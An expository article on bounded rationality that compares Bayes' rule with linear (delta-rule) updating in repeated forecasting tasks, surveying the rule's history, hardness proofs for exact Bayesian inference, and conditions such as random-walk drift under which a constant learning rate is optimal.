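# Bounded rationality and linear updating in repeated prediction tasks

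## Bayes' rule, linear updating and limited computation

Bounded rationality is decision making by an agent with limited time, memory and computing power. Much of the research on it uses a simple task in which a person repeatedly forecasts something and sees the outcome after each forecast. Shopkeepers do this when they order stock every week, and analysts do it when they predict a company's earnings every year. After each outcome, the forecaster has to decide how far to move the old forecast. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives an exact answer, but applying it can take a lot of calculation. A simpler method is to move the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome. Psychologists and economists have both proposed this "linear" method as a description of what people do. How much accuracy people lose by using it depends heavily on the task.

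Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed a repeated prediction task in the laboratory. Students classified vessels on a maritime display with the help of an automated adviser. After each vessel, they learned whether the adviser had been right, then used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the probability that its next classification would be correct. Each session contained 120 or 160 of these judgments. In most conditions, the adviser's true accuracy changed during the session, and nobody told the students when.

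In all tasks of this kind, B(t) is the forecast for period t and X(t) is the outcome. X(t) is 1 or 0 when the forecaster is predicting whether something will happen, and can be any number when the forecaster is predicting a quantity such as inflation. The prediction error is X(t) − B(t).

### Simon's proposal

Economic theory in the early 1950s assumed a decision maker with ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate the best available action. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) wanted to replace this "global rationality" with a kind suited to the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have. He saw no evidence that anyone performs the calculations that the theory assumed in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow roughly 10^24 legal variations.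 A player who searches only until finding a clearly good position could examine fewer than 100 variations from the two starting positions that Simon tried.

Simon's other main example is closer to forecasting. Each day, a man selling a house must set the lowest price he would accept. To set it optimally, he needs to know the probability distribution of offers for every future day. Simon's less well-informed seller starts with a high price and gradually adjusts it as offers arrive, without calculating any probabilities. Simon thought that people could adjust this way in a wide range of circumstances, and that they found it good enough.

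The phrase "bounded rationality" came slightly later, in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The same entry describes a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised with his own theory of probability. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for that cost, but suspected that trying to do so would lead to a paradox.

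Later researchers used the phrase in different ways. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, distinguish work in Simon's tradition, which builds people's limits into the standard of good reasoning, from work following Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which catalogues the biases that shortcuts produce. They complain that researchers have often used the term loosely, without stating what the limits are or how they constrain performance. Their remedy, resource-rational analysis, derives the behaviour that is best once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Calling a forecaster boundedly rational therefore does not tell us whether the forecasts are good.

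### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the forecaster's odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

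Suppose a student believes that the automated adviser is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and starts with even odds. A correct classification has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favour of the higher accuracy, so the odds become 1.5 to 1. If the adviser then makes a mistake, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the odds fall to 0.375 to 1, which gives the higher accuracy a probability of about 0.27. The student's probability that the adviser will classify the next vessel correctly is the average of the two accuracies weighted by these beliefs, 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.6, or about 0.68.

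If the mistake had come first, the student would have ended at the same odds, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this property "path independence". It holds here because the adviser's accuracy stays fixed. If the accuracy can change, older outcomes are weaker evidence of its current level, so Bayes' rule gives more weight to recent ones.

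Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. A forecaster with several independent pieces of evidence can add up their log likelihood ratios and update once, as *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) shows in connection with neural networks.

### The linear rule

The linear rule, which also goes by the names delta rule, exponential smoothing and adaptive expectations, is

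B(t+1) = B(t) + α(X(t) − B(t))

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the forecast never changes, and at α = 1 it equals the last outcome. With α = 0.3, a forecast of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a success. Each update takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition, and the forecaster has to remember only the current forecast.

That one number nevertheless contains the whole history. Rearranging the rule gives B(t+1) = αX(t) + (1 − α)B(t). Writing out B(t) in the same way, then B(t−1), and so on back to the first forecast, gives

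B(t+1) = αX(t) + α(1 − α)X(t−1) + α(1 − α)²X(t−2) + … + (1 − α)^t B(1)

The forecast is thus a weighted average of all past outcomes and the starting guess, with weights that shrink by the factor 1 − α at each step into the past. For α = 0.3 the latest outcome has a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21, the next 0.147, and the tenth back only 0.012. Klumpp (2005), in *Linear Learning in Changing Environments*, describes the speed of this decay by a half-life, the time in which an outcome's weight falls to half its initial value. Setting (1 − α)^h equal to ½ and solving for h gives

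half-life = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α)

The half-life is just under two periods at a learning rate of 0.3, about six and a half at 0.1, and nearly 23 at 0.03.

The order of outcomes matters because the weights depend on recency. With a starting estimate of 0.5 and α = 0.3, a success followed by a failure gives 0.455, while a failure followed by a success gives 0.545. If the forecaster's target never changes, this difference is a mistake, because the two sequences contain the same information.

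### Two meanings of "linear"

The literature uses "linear updating" for two different things. The linear rule above is linear in the forecast itself. Other authors mean a rule that is linear in the logarithm of the odds:

log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + λ × log likelihood ratio

The log-odds rule puts a weight δ on the prior and a weight λ on the evidence, and it reduces to Bayes' rule when both equal 1. The economist David Grether published an influential, closely related version in 1980. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) holds δ at 1 and lets only λ vary. A person underreacts to the evidence when λ is below 1 and overreacts when it is above 1.

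An example shows how the rules differ. A hidden state is either A or B and does not change, and each signal names the true state with probability 0.9. A forecaster starts at 0.5 and receives the signals A, A and B. The table gives the resulting probability of state A under Bayes' rule, under a log-odds rule with δ = 1 and λ = 0.5, and under the linear rule with α = 0.5, which codes signal A as X = 1 and signal B as X = 0.

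| Signal | Bayes' rule | Log-odds rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The log-odds rule and the linear rule give the same belief after one signal and similar beliefs after two, but they diverge after the third signal, which contradicts the first two. Under the log-odds rule, as under Bayes' rule, the third signal cancels one of the earlier A signals, and the belief returns to 0.75. Under the linear rule, it outweighs both earlier signals, and the forecaster now considers state B more likely. An experiment that gave each person only one signal could not distinguish the two rules.

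A log-odds rule also produces fading memory if δ is below 1. With δ = 0.9, evidence from ten steps ago has 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its original weight. The log-odds rule discounts the log likelihood ratio of each old signal, whereas the linear rule discounts the old outcome.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) compares many models of how people revise their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy. One of them is easy to confuse with the linear rule, but it moves the belief by a constant fraction of the step that Bayes' rule prescribes, whereas the linear rule moves it part of the way towards the latest observation. A person who literally followed this model would have to compute the Bayesian answer first, so it could hardly save effort.

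### A case in which Bayes' rule is linear

Linear updating and Bayesian updating are not always rivals. Take an adviser with a fixed but unknown success rate, which could be anything between 0 and 1. A convenient way to express the initial uncertainty is a Beta distribution, a family of curves over that interval with two parameters, a and b, which work like counts of successes and failures seen in advance. After n outcomes, k of them successes, the Bayesian simply adds the new counts to the old ones. The mean of the resulting distribution, which is also the forecast for the next outcome, is

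m = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Strickland and colleagues used this model as their Bayesian candidate. Now write N for a + b + n. One more outcome X raises the total to N + 1, and the new mean is

(N × m + X) / (N + 1) = m + (X − m) / (N + 1)

This is the linear rule with a learning rate of 1/(N + 1). It differs from the version with a fixed α only in that the rate falls as observations accumulate.

With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, a and b are both 1. After 7 successes in 10 trials, the Bayesian mean is 8/12, or 0.667. The learning rate for the eleventh trial is 1/13, so a success would raise the mean to 9/13, or 0.692, and a failure would lower it to 0.615. A forecaster who also starts at 0.667 but uses a fixed α of 0.3 would move to 0.767 after a success and 0.467 after a failure. The Bayesian's learning rate was 1/3 for the first outcome and 1/4 for the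 second, so a forecaster who keeps α at 0.3 responds to every outcome about as strongly as the Bayesian responded to the first.

Similar reasoning appears in engineering. *Distributed Estimation and Learning over Heterogeneous Networks* (2016), which studies networks of agents that pool their data, notes that linear schemes must adjust their weights to the sizes of the initial samples, while log-linear schemes can keep their coefficients fixed.

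The fixed rate saves very little effort here, since the Bayesian has to remember two numbers, the mean and the count, and the fixed-rate forecaster one. It saves more in the setting that Klumpp studies, where the hidden state is one of several categories and may switch at any time. There, a forecaster using the linear rule only takes a weighted average, while a Bayesian multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the latest signal, rescales the results so that they sum to 1, and then shifts some probability between states to allow for a switch.

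### Underreaction, overreaction and error

Underreaction, or conservatism, means revising a belief less than Bayes' rule requires, and overreaction means revising it more. Psychologists have often reported underreaction in experiments with a fixed unknown state. In the example above, the fixed-rate forecaster overreacted, moving by 0.100, almost four times the 0.026 required by Bayes' rule. The forecaster had slightly underreacted to the first outcome, when the Bayesian rate was 0.333.

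Both terms are relative to a benchmark, which depends on how the outcomes arise. If somebody might have replaced the adviser's software halfway through the session, a Bayesian who knew this would discount the early outcomes and respond more strongly to the late ones. A learning rate of 0.3 might then be about right, or even too low. A researcher who calls a response an overreaction is therefore making an assumption about the task that the person being tested may not share.

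The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared prediction errors. For an estimate B of a fixed quantity θ it splits into two parts, as the textbook chapter *Bias, variance, and estimators* derives:

mean squared error = (average of B − θ)² + variance of B

The first part is the squared bias. The cross term in the expansion drops out because deviations of B from its own average average to zero. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman described errors in human judgment in similar everyday terms, defining bias as the average error and noise as the variability of the errors.

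Under the linear rule, the size of the variance part depends on the learning rate α. Suppose the true success rate is always 0.7 and outcomes are independent. With a fixed α, the forecasts average 0.7 in the long run, so they have no bias, but they keep fluctuating. Their variance V satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + α² × 0.21, where 0.21 = 0.7 × 0.3 is the variance of a single outcome, so V = 0.21 × α/(2 − α). For α = 0.3, V is 0.037, a standard deviation of 0.19, and the mean squared error in predicting the next outcome is 0.21 + 0.037 = 0.247. This is only slightly better than the 0.250 from ignoring the evidence and always forecasting 0.5. For α = 0.03, the error is 0.213, close to the 0.210 of a forecaster who knows the true rate.

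Is this fluctuation noise? In the sense that matters for explaining people's errors, it is not. Two people who apply the same rule to the same outcomes give identical forecasts, and anyone who knows the rule can work out how far off they will be. Strickland and colleagues keep the two things apart by treating each reported judgment as the value that a learning rule produces plus a random disturbance. De Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, make a similar separation for company analysts, whom they compare with a statistical forecast from public data:

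analyst's mean squared error = statistical forecast's mean squared error − information advantage + mean squared bias + noise variance

The information advantage is the gain in accuracy from information that the analyst has and the statistical model lacks. Bias is the part of the forecast's deviation from the rational forecast that is predictable from the analyst's own information, and noise is the unpredictable remainder. By these definitions, an analyst whose errors average zero can still be biased, by forecasting too high after every success and too low after every failure.

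### Origins of the linear rule

In psychology, the rule began as a model of behaviour, with no reference to beliefs. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller started the approach in 1951, as Coufal recounts in a paper on their model. *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1953) applied it to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people choosing between two options. Such models track how the probability of making a response changes. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing an option rises by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1 each time that option proves correct, and falls by the same fraction of its distance from 0 each time the other option proves correct.

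This is the same linear rule, but it has different consequences when B is a frequency of choice. Suppose the left option is correct on 70% of trials. The model predicts that people will come to choose left about 70% of the time, which makes them right on 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always choosing left would make them right on 70%, so choosing left at a rate of 0.7 lowers their accuracy, even though 0.7 would be the correct probability to state. *A Linear Model for a Continuum of Responses* (Suppes, 1959) extended the approach to tasks in which the response and the correct answer can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, which makes it closer to numerical forecasting.

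In *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, Rescorla and Wagner (1972) propose that prediction error drives learning. In their model, an animal's expectation of an outcome, such as a shock, is the sum of the associative strengths of all the cues present, and each of those strengths changes in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and this sum. Summing the strengths explains a finding called blocking. If an animal has learned that a light fully predicts a shock, and the light then appears together with a tone before the same shock, the animal learns almost nothing about the tone because the prediction error is already zero. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, trace the model's spread into research on human categorisation and judgments of correlation, and note that its learning rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule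 used to train simple neural networks.

Economists arrived at the same equation while studying prices. Phillip Cagan used it in 1956 to describe how people's expectations of inflation adjust during hyperinflations, and Marc Nerlove soon applied it to farmers' expectations of crop prices. The main objection to these "adaptive expectations" was that they can be wrong in the same direction indefinitely. If inflation rises by one percentage point every year, a forecaster with a learning rate of α will eventually be 1/α points too low each year, or 3.3 points for α = 0.3. People with money at stake should notice such an error, and John Muth's theory of rational expectations, published in 1961, assumed that they do. His theory largely displaced the linear rule in macroeconomics. Muth had also given the rule its best defence in a 1960 paper, where he showed that exponential smoothing has the smallest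 error variance of any linear forecast for one kind of randomly drifting series.

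## Proofs that exact Bayesian updating can be too costly to compute

Computer scientists have proved that for some problems, no efficient method can apply Bayes' rule exactly, whether a person or a machine uses it. This is a reason to expect people to use simple rules such as the linear rule, but most of those problems are far more complicated than forecasting whether an automated adviser will be right.

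### What a hardness proof establishes

Computer scientists judge a method by how its number of steps grows with n, the size of the problem's description. A method runs in polynomial time if it takes at most C × n^k steps for some constants C and k. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no facts takes 2^n steps, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 10^30 for n = 100. A problem is tractable if a single polynomial-time method solves every instance of it.

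The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense, and NP contains those for which a proposed solution is quick to check. The standard example in NP is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula that combines true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT is true for at least one assignment of values. Checking one assignment is easy, but each extra variable doubles the number of assignments. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in November 2026, as Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

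Hardness proofs therefore work by reduction. The researcher finds a quick way to translate any SAT formula into an instance of another problem, so that solving the instance shows whether the formula can be true. An efficient method for the other problem could then be used to solve SAT, and every other problem in NP, efficiently. Such a problem is called NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every instance of it, although many instances may be easy.

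### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. Inference means computing the probability of one variable from the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode a SAT formula. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin flip, and further variables compute the ANDs, ORs and NOTs. The probability that the last variable is true equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

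Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. According to the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, this holds for any guaranteed absolute error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without using the evidence, so any better guarantee is NP-hard to achieve. Randomised methods cannot achieve one efficiently unless they can also solve every NP problem efficiently.

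In 1997 the same two researchers found a large class of easier networks, in which a randomised method can approximate the answer efficiently. Huggins describes the condition in terms of a ratio for each value of each variable, which is the highest probability that the variable's parents can give that value divided by the lowest. The largest of these ratios must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. The SAT network violates this condition because its logical variables have probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. An adviser that is right either 90% or 60% of the time satisfies it, with ratios of 1.5 for correct classifications and 4 for mistakes.

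The time exact inference takes also depends on the network's shape. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) builds on a known result about treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a simple tree. If treewidth stays below a fixed limit, exact inference takes time proportional to the network's size. A hidden state that changes from period to period and produces one observation each time forms a chain, which has the lowest possible treewidth.

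Kwisthout and colleagues also argued that an efficient general method requires low treewidth, but their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) summarises. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave a second refutation. Low treewidth may still be necessary, but this argument no longer supports that claim.

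Cooper's theorem still holds because it assumes only P ≠ NP, and the running time OpenAI proved still grows faster than any polynomial. Inference has not become faster in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

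### Learning from other people

Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, study people who each receive one private signal about a fixed state and then repeatedly tell their neighbours in a network what they believe. After the first round of announcements, each person only has to add the neighbours' log likelihood ratios to their own. After the second round, the neighbours' announcements may repeat evidence the listener has already counted. A Bayesian must therefore work out which combinations of private signals could have produced all the announcements they have heard.

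Exact Bayesian updating from other people's announcements is NP-hard even with two states and two possible signals. For the version in which people announce only the more likely state, the proof uses vertex covers. In a graph made of dots joined by lines, a vertex cover is a set of dots that touches every line. It is NP-hard to tell graphs with a fairly small cover from graphs in which every cover includes nearly all the dots. Hazła and colleagues represent each dot by a person with a private signal of 0 or 1, and each line by a person who hears from the two people at its ends and announces 1 if either of them received a 1. If everyone representing a line announces 1, an observer who hears them knows that the dots with signal 1 form a vertex cover. How strongly this favours state 1 depends on how many such dots there are likely to be, which depends on whether the graph has a small cover.

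In this construction, the correct Bayesian belief is almost certain of one state or the other, but the observer cannot efficiently compute which, so rounding the answer would not help. However, the combinations of signals that cause this difficulty arise with exponentially small probability, and Hazła and colleagues do not suggest that such networks are common. They also give an efficient method for choosing among a finite set of actions in networks where each person directly observes everyone who influences them indirectly.

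### Knowing the process but not the likelihoods

Exact updating is hard in networks and groups because they contain many variables. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that it can be hard even in a decision with two states, two actions and two possible signals. The agent knows the prior, the payoffs and how the signals arise, but isn't given the likelihoods. For example, an investor may understand how a company's condition, its records, its managers' choices and the audit lead to the published accounts, but not know how probable those accounts would be if the company were in trouble.

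Liu represents the process as a circuit of logical operations that turns the state and a string of random bits into a signal. Running the circuit once is easy, but finding the likelihood of a signal means counting the random strings that produce it, and r random bits allow 2^r strings. If one action is best in every state, the agent can always take it. In all other cases, Liu shows that no polynomial-time method can pick the best action after every signal from every such process, provided that P ≠ PP. The class PP includes the majority version of SAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Since PP contains NP, P ≠ PP is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP.

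A small example shows how the reduction works. States A and B are equally likely and the agent must guess which is true. Take any formula and let z be the unknown share of assignments that satisfy it. The process draws a random assignment, checks the formula, and emits the signal "high" or "low". If the assignment satisfies the formula, "high" has probability 0.6 in state A and 0.4 in state B. If it does not, the two probabilities trade places. Overall, "high" has a likelihood of 0.4 + 0.2z in state A and 0.6 − 0.2z in state B. These sum to 1, so Bayes' rule gives

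P(A | high) = 0.4 + 0.2z

State A is the better guess exactly when z is above one half, so an agent who always made the better guess would answer the majority question for every formula. Liu's full proof adds a step to rule out ties and covers any finite set of states and actions.

That much precision is unnecessary in practice. With 100 variables, z might exceed one half by only 2^-100, and the wrong guess would then lower the chance of being right by about 3 × 10^-31. Liu therefore relaxes the requirement and asks the agent to earn only some fraction c of the best expected payoff after every signal. If a right guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0.5, always guessing A guarantees half of the best payoff without using the signal. If P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee more than half.

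The proof uses a process that emits a special signal only when a random assignment satisfies a formula, with one formula for state A and another for state B. If only B's formula is satisfiable, the signal reveals state B, and guessing A earns only half. So if an agent guaranteed to earn more than half guesses A, B's formula is not the only satisfiable one, and a solver can safely discard it. To solve any SAT problem, the solver sets the first variable to true in one copy of the formula and to false in the other, uses the agent's guess to discard one copy, and repeats this with each remaining variable. It then checks the one assignment that is left.

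Approximation fails here because the guarantee must hold for every signal, however rare. If one assignment in 2^100 satisfies B's formula, the special signal appears about once in 10^30 draws in state B, and an agent who misreads it loses almost nothing on average. Liu also considers average payoffs, which remain hard to achieve when the number of possible signals can grow exponentially. This result requires a further assumption, on which the security of several cryptographic systems also depends.

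With a limited number of signals, M, sampling works. The agent simulates the process N times in each state, counts how often each signal appears, and uses the frequencies as likelihoods. To earn a fraction c of the best average payoff with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs a number of simulations that grows in proportion to

(M + log(1/δ)) / (1 − c)²

With payoffs of 1 and 0.5 and two signals, Liu's bound implies that about 3,600 simulations per state are enough to achieve 95% of the best payoff with 95% confidence. With 100 signals, about 52,000 are enough.

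### The cost of ordinary forecasting tasks

Experimenters usually give people much easier problems, and often state the likelihoods. In an urn problem, a person sees balls drawn with replacement from one of two urns and judges which urn it is. If one urn is 70% red and the other 30% red, each red ball adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log odds of the mostly red urn, and each non-red ball subtracts the same amount, so exact updating takes one addition per ball. A person could also just count how many more red balls than non-red balls have appeared. Three more red balls give odds of (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, in favor of the mostly red urn.

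Updating takes more computation when the hidden state can switch among K values. The forecaster keeps a probability for each value. To allow for a switch, the forecaster computes each new probability by summing contributions from all K old values, which takes K² multiplications in total. Weighting by the likelihood of the latest observation and rescaling take about 2K more operations. Each period therefore takes about 8 operations for two values and 120 for ten, however long the task lasts.

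The cost does rise over time if the hidden quantity can jump to any value at an unknown change point. Suppose an adviser's success rate has a 10% chance of changing before each trial after the first, and that every new rate is a fresh draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Outcomes from before the latest change are then irrelevant. An exact Bayesian filter, which updates after each outcome, needs a separate hypothesis for every possible time of that change, with its own probability and its own count of successes. After one success and one failure, the list for the third trial is:

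| Latest change | Probability | Outcomes that still count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None so far | 0.77 | Success, failure | 0.50 |
| Before trial 2 | 0.13 | Failure | 0.33 |
| Before trial 3 | 0.10 | None | 0.50 |

The overall forecast is the average weighted by these probabilities, 0.48. After each outcome, the filter reweights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule and moves 10% of the total probability to a new hypothesis that a change has just occurred, which adds one entry to the list. By trial 120, when the shorter sessions in Strickland and colleagues' experiment ended, the list has 120 entries and the filter has handled 7,260 across all trials, while the linear rule would have needed 120 updates.

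The total grows only with the square of the number of trials, so the task is tractable by the standards of computer science. A laptop finishes it instantly, but no one could do it mentally. A task can exceed human memory and arithmetic long before it counts as hard in complexity theory. Approximations to the filter that keep only a few hypotheses, or just one, need less computation.

### Errors where Bayes' rule is cheap

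The hardness results show that no agent with realistic computing power can be Bayesian in every environment, but they don't explain why people make mistakes in urn problems, where exact updating requires only a running count. Liu states that the theorems concern the worst case and that particular processes may be easy to interpret.

People also get the Monty Hall problem wrong, though it takes little computation. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. The host would open door 3 with probability 1/2 if the prize were behind door 1, and with probability 1 if it were behind door 2. The prize is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1, so the contestant should switch.

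Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, attribute such errors to chains of inference that stop too early. One of their examples is a sealed-bid auction for an object whose value is the sum of two bidders' private signals. Winning with a low bid implies that the rival also bid low and so probably had a low signal. A bidder who doesn't consider what winning would imply overestimates the object's value. In an ascending auction the chain is shorter because the rival's bid is visible, and experiments have found behaviour closer to the rational benchmark. The model has only five variables, so worst-case hardness does not explain the difference between the two auctions.

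People might still solve easy problems with shortcuts they developed for hard ones. Hardness would then explain why they have shortcuts, but not why they would use the linear rule rather than another quick method. The approximation results also show that no efficient rule, including the linear rule, is guaranteed to come close to the Bayesian answer in the worst cases. Where the linear rule does come close, the structure of the task must explain why.

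## When a linear rule forecasts as well as Bayes' rule

The linear rule's accuracy relative to Bayes' rule depends mainly on how the hidden quantity behind the observations changes. If it never changes, a constant learning rate makes the linear rule permanently less accurate. If it drifts in small random steps, Bayes' rule converges to the linear rule and the difference disappears. If it switches between distinct states, the two rules give different beliefs but usually lead to the same decision. The comparisons below favour the Bayesian by assuming they know exactly how noisy the observations are and how fast the hidden quantity tends to change.

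### A mean that never changes

Suppose every observation equals a fixed mean plus independent noise with variance σ². Nobody can predict the noise, so even a forecaster who knows the mean has a mean squared error of σ². Any other forecaster has additional error from misjudging the mean.

A Bayesian who starts with no information about the mean, and who knows that the noise has a normal distribution, forecasts the average of the n observations so far. That average has a variance of σ²/n, so the mean squared error in predicting the next observation is

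σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

The excess over σ² disappears as n grows. This forecaster's learning rate is 1 for the first observation, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

With a constant learning rate α, the forecast never settles. As in the earlier example of a fixed success rate, its long-run variance is α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single observation. Adding the unpredictable noise gives

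long-run mean squared error = σ² + σ²α/(2 − α) = 2σ²/(2 − α)

For α = 0.3, the linear forecaster's mean squared error settles at 1.18σ², about 18% above the minimum. The Bayesian forecaster's error is lower than that after six observations. For α = 0.1, the linear forecaster's error settles at 5% above the minimum, and the Bayesian needs 20 observations to beat it.

A lower rate reduces the permanent excess, but the forecaster takes longer to recover from a bad starting guess. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) gives the time scale on which the squared deviation approaches its long-run level as 1/(α(2 − α)), which is about 2 observations for α = 0.3 and 17 for α = 0.03. Suppose the starting guess is wrong by two standard deviations of the noise. After 20 observations, the mean squared error is 2.2σ² at a rate of 0.03 and 1.18σ² at a rate of 0.3. The lower rate gives a smaller error only after 53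 observations. A fairly high constant rate can therefore be sensible in a short task, even though the mean is fixed.

### A mean that drifts

Now suppose the mean takes a random step between observations. The steps are independent, average zero, and have variance s × σ², so s is the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. Statisticians call this a random walk plus noise, or the local level model. A shop's weekly sales might behave this way if demand drifts slowly and each week also has temporary ups and downs.

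The Bayesian method for this problem is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps two numbers, the forecast and the forecaster's remaining uncertainty about the mean. If the noise and the steps have normal distributions, those two numbers describe the Bayesian's entire belief. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, derives the filter step by step. Write the uncertainty before an observation as a variance of P × σ². The learning rate for that observation is

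k = P / (P + 1)

k is the share of the expected squared prediction error that comes from uncertainty about the mean, and noise accounts for the rest. The forecaster moves the forecast by k times the prediction error, which cuts the uncertainty from P to k. The next random step adds s, so the new P is k + s.

With s = 0, a forecaster who starts with no information gets learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in the case of a fixed mean. With s = 0.1, the rates are 1, 0.52, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.30, and they reach 0.27 by the eighth observation. They stop falling there because each random step adds as much uncertainty as each observation removes. Substituting P = k + s into the formula for k gives k² + sk − s = 0, and the positive solution is

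best learning rate = (−s + √(s² + 4s)) / 2

From then on, the Bayesian is using the linear rule with a constant rate.

Muth published this result in 1960. Milton Friedman had assumed that consumers forecast their income by exponential smoothing, and had defended the assumption only as plausible. As QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains, Muth looked for a kind of series that would make Friedman's rule the best forecast, and found the random walk plus noise. In QuantEcon's example, the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, so s is 1/25 and the best learning rate is 0.18.

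Pollock's short proof in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)* starts from the changes between successive observations. Temporary noise that raises one observation increases the change from the previous observation and reduces the change to the next by the same amount. Neighbouring changes are therefore negatively correlated, with coefficient −1/(s + 2), and changes further apart are uncorrelated. In any series with this pattern, each change equals a new prediction error minus a fixed share θ of the previous error. The best forecast is therefore the latest observation minus θ times the latest prediction error, which is the linear rule with α = 1 − θ.

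In Muth's model, the linear rule has the smallest mean squared error of any linear forecast, though a non-linear forecast may do better if the distributions are not normal. When they are normal, no forecast has a smaller error. The forecast for the next period is also the best forecast for every later period, because the future steps average zero.

Solving the formula for s gives s = α²/(1 − α), so every constant rate between 0 and 1 is optimal for some amount of drift. A rate of 0.3 is optimal when the drift variance is about 13% of the noise variance, and a rate of 0.1 when it is about 1%.

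A forecaster who uses the wrong rate has a long-run mean squared error of

σ² + σ²(α² + s) / (α(2 − α))

The derivation is the same as for the fixed success rate, except that each period's random step adds s × σ² to the variance. For s = 0.1 the formula gives:

| Learning rate | Mean squared error, in units of σ² | Excess over the best rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.58 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.4% |
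| 0.27 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 1.47 | 7% |
| 1.00 | 2.10 | 53% |

Any rate from 0.20 to 0.35 loses less than 2%, so a forecaster needs only a rough idea of s. Experiments can test whether people choose a rate in this range.

### A mean that jumps

If the drift comes as rare, large jumps with the same overall variance, the best constant rate stays the same, but the linear rule no longer matches Bayes' rule. A very large prediction error suggests that the mean has just jumped, so a Bayesian raises the learning rate for a while, which a forecaster with a constant rate cannot do.

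*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) uses a fictional share to illustrate the difficulty of choosing a fixed learning rate. The share's average price jumps from $10 to $20, with a noise variance of 1. Without noise, a forecaster with a learning rate of 0.2 moves from $10 to $12 after the first new price and reaches only $16.70 after five. At a rate of 0.8, the forecast reaches $19.60 after two prices. In stable periods, however, the formula for a fixed mean gives a mean squared error of 1.67 at a rate of 0.8, compared with 1.11 at a rate of 0.2.

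Wilson and colleagues also calculated the best constant learning rate when the mean is redrawn from a fixed distribution after each change point. The best rate generally rises with the probability of a change, but it falls almost to zero when changes happen on nearly every trial, because the best forecast is then close to the long-run average.

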